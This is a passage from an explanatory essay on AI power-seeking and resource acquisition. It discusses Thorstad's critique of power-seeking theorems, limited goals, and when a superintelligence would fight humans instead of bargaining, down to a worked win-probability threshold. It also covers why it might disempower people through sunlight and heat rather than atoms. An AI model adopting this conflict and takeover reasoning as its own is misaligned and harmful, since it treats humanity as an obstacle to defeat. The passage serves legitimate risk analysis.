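Thorstad also makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. One is that resisting shutdown matters mainly if an agent already has a dangerous goal, and the theorems do not show that it would have one. Another imagines a designer replacing the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either AI is easy to make safe, or counting states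 is a poor way to predict what an agent will want.

The second conclusion is more plausible. Most goals do not depend on which pattern of bits a memory chip holds. Counting possible states would still make every extra chip look overwhelmingly attractive, because a memory of n bits has 2^n states.

His remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

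In their theorem, Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with the agent's actual utility function and ask whether more resources would raise total utility, rather than counting states or rearranging rewards. In their terms, Thorstad won't rob the bank because he cares a lot about the people it would harm, which makes his Δu large. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which goals AI systems will have, which a theorem about the usefulness of resources cannot settle.

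### Limited goals

Some goals conflict with acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Such goals are rare, but people could design an AI with a milder version, such as a strong preference for staying within a fixed budget.

Another idea is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, for example one that stops inspecting its paperclips at 99 per cent certainty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not convinced that this would be safe, because one easy way to meet the standard is to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit. The first agent would have no reason to reject such a plan, though it would have no reason to seek it either.

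Converting the Earth's crust into machines would take about 3,100 years even if the planet's surface were at 1,000 kelvin, so an agent that needed an answer within a year would gain almost nothing from most of that rock. But if the agent could build as fast as Drexler's factories, it would need less than a day to make the much smaller machine required to use all the Earth's sunlight.

Similarly, an impatient agent that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year gives a benefit 3,100 years away only about 3 × 10^-14 of its full value. But Bostrom points out that such an agent need never stop expanding. If launching a spaceship today is worth the cost, the same launch in a million years would be too, because discounting shrinks its benefits and costs by the same factor.

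An agent whose goal is limited to one place can also have a use for resources from elsewhere. Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still use matter from other places to build defences, or computers that work out how best to arrange the planet.

If a goal is about particular people, whether more computation serves it depends on the goal's details. An agent that wanted those people to live as they chose would work against its goal by taking the land and sunlight they depend on. One that wanted only to keep them alive might confine them and use everything else. The same difference appears in the toy universe of bits, where the agent cares about a region but not about what the inhabitants want there.

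### The cost of conflict

Resources that belong to someone else are rarely easy to take. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that an AI's decision to attack depends on whether it expects more utility from conflict or from cooperation. An AI that might defeat humanity but is not confident that it would has less reason to fight than one that is confident.

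How much an AI would risk for more computation depends on how much it values the extra computation. Suppose people offer it 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. It can accept, or fight for all of the sunlight and get nothing if it loses. Over 4.5 billion years, all of the sunlight would power enough computation to try every setting of 181 switches, while 1 per cent would be enough for 175. An AI that values each extra switch equally should fight only if its chance of winning is above 175/181, or about 97 per cent. An AI that wants to run as many minds as possible could run a hundred times as many if it won, so it should fight if its chance is above 1 per cent.

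Bargaining could therefore work well with an agent whose returns diminish quickly, unless it is almost certain to win. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect an agent to trade with people while trade is its easiest way to get resources, but to stop if it can gain far more by force. Bostrom adds that agents unsure whether other superintelligences exist face strategic problems that nobody fully understands yet.

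### From computation to atoms

An agent that wants more computing may still have little use for more atoms. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, computational work requires time, energy, entropy and free energy. Power and cooling limit a planetary machine long before it runs out of matter, so more atoms would give it more memory and larger radiators but hardly any more operations per second.

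A superintelligence would have only a weak motive to kill people for their atoms, contrary to a popular version of the argument, because all living things together weigh less than a five-millionth as much as the Earth's crust. Reversible machines benefit most from extra matter, but if one had already used the whole crust, adding every living thing would raise its output by only about one part in 11 million.

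The energy in living things is not worth much more in the long run. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, using a figure from Freitas, put the chemical energy of plants and animals at about 10^8 joules per average square metre of land. Sunlight delivers about 10^7 joules a day to the same area, so burning everything on it would provide about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Living matter is a convenient early source of carbon for multiplying machines, but limestone and other sediments contain almost 90,000 times as much carbon, and a machine that can process them has little need for the carbon in forests or people.

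Sunlight and radiating surface are much more valuable. A machine that covered the land with solar panels would shade the crops, and one that ran on fusion could make the planet too hot for people. Either could cause human extinction without using any atoms from human bodies. This fits Soares's claim in the same interview that if an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own goals, "we tend to die as a side effect".

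An agent that could collect the Sun's whole output would have less to gain from the Earth, which intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that computers may be easier to cool in space, but an indifferent agent would still take the Earth's share if it gained more than the resources it used to take it. By their theorem, even a slight concern for people could change this. An agent whose utility was proportional to the energy it collected would spare the Earth if leaving the planet as it is were worth more to it than a two-billionth of what it gained from the rest of the Sun's light.

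The agent gives up much more by sparing the Earth if it does not yet have collectors in space. At that stage, the Earth's sunlight and fuel are almost its entire energy supply, and leaving them to people would slow its growth. An agent that cared only slightly about people might therefore spare the Earth if it already controlled the Sun's output, but exploit the planet while it was still working toward that control.
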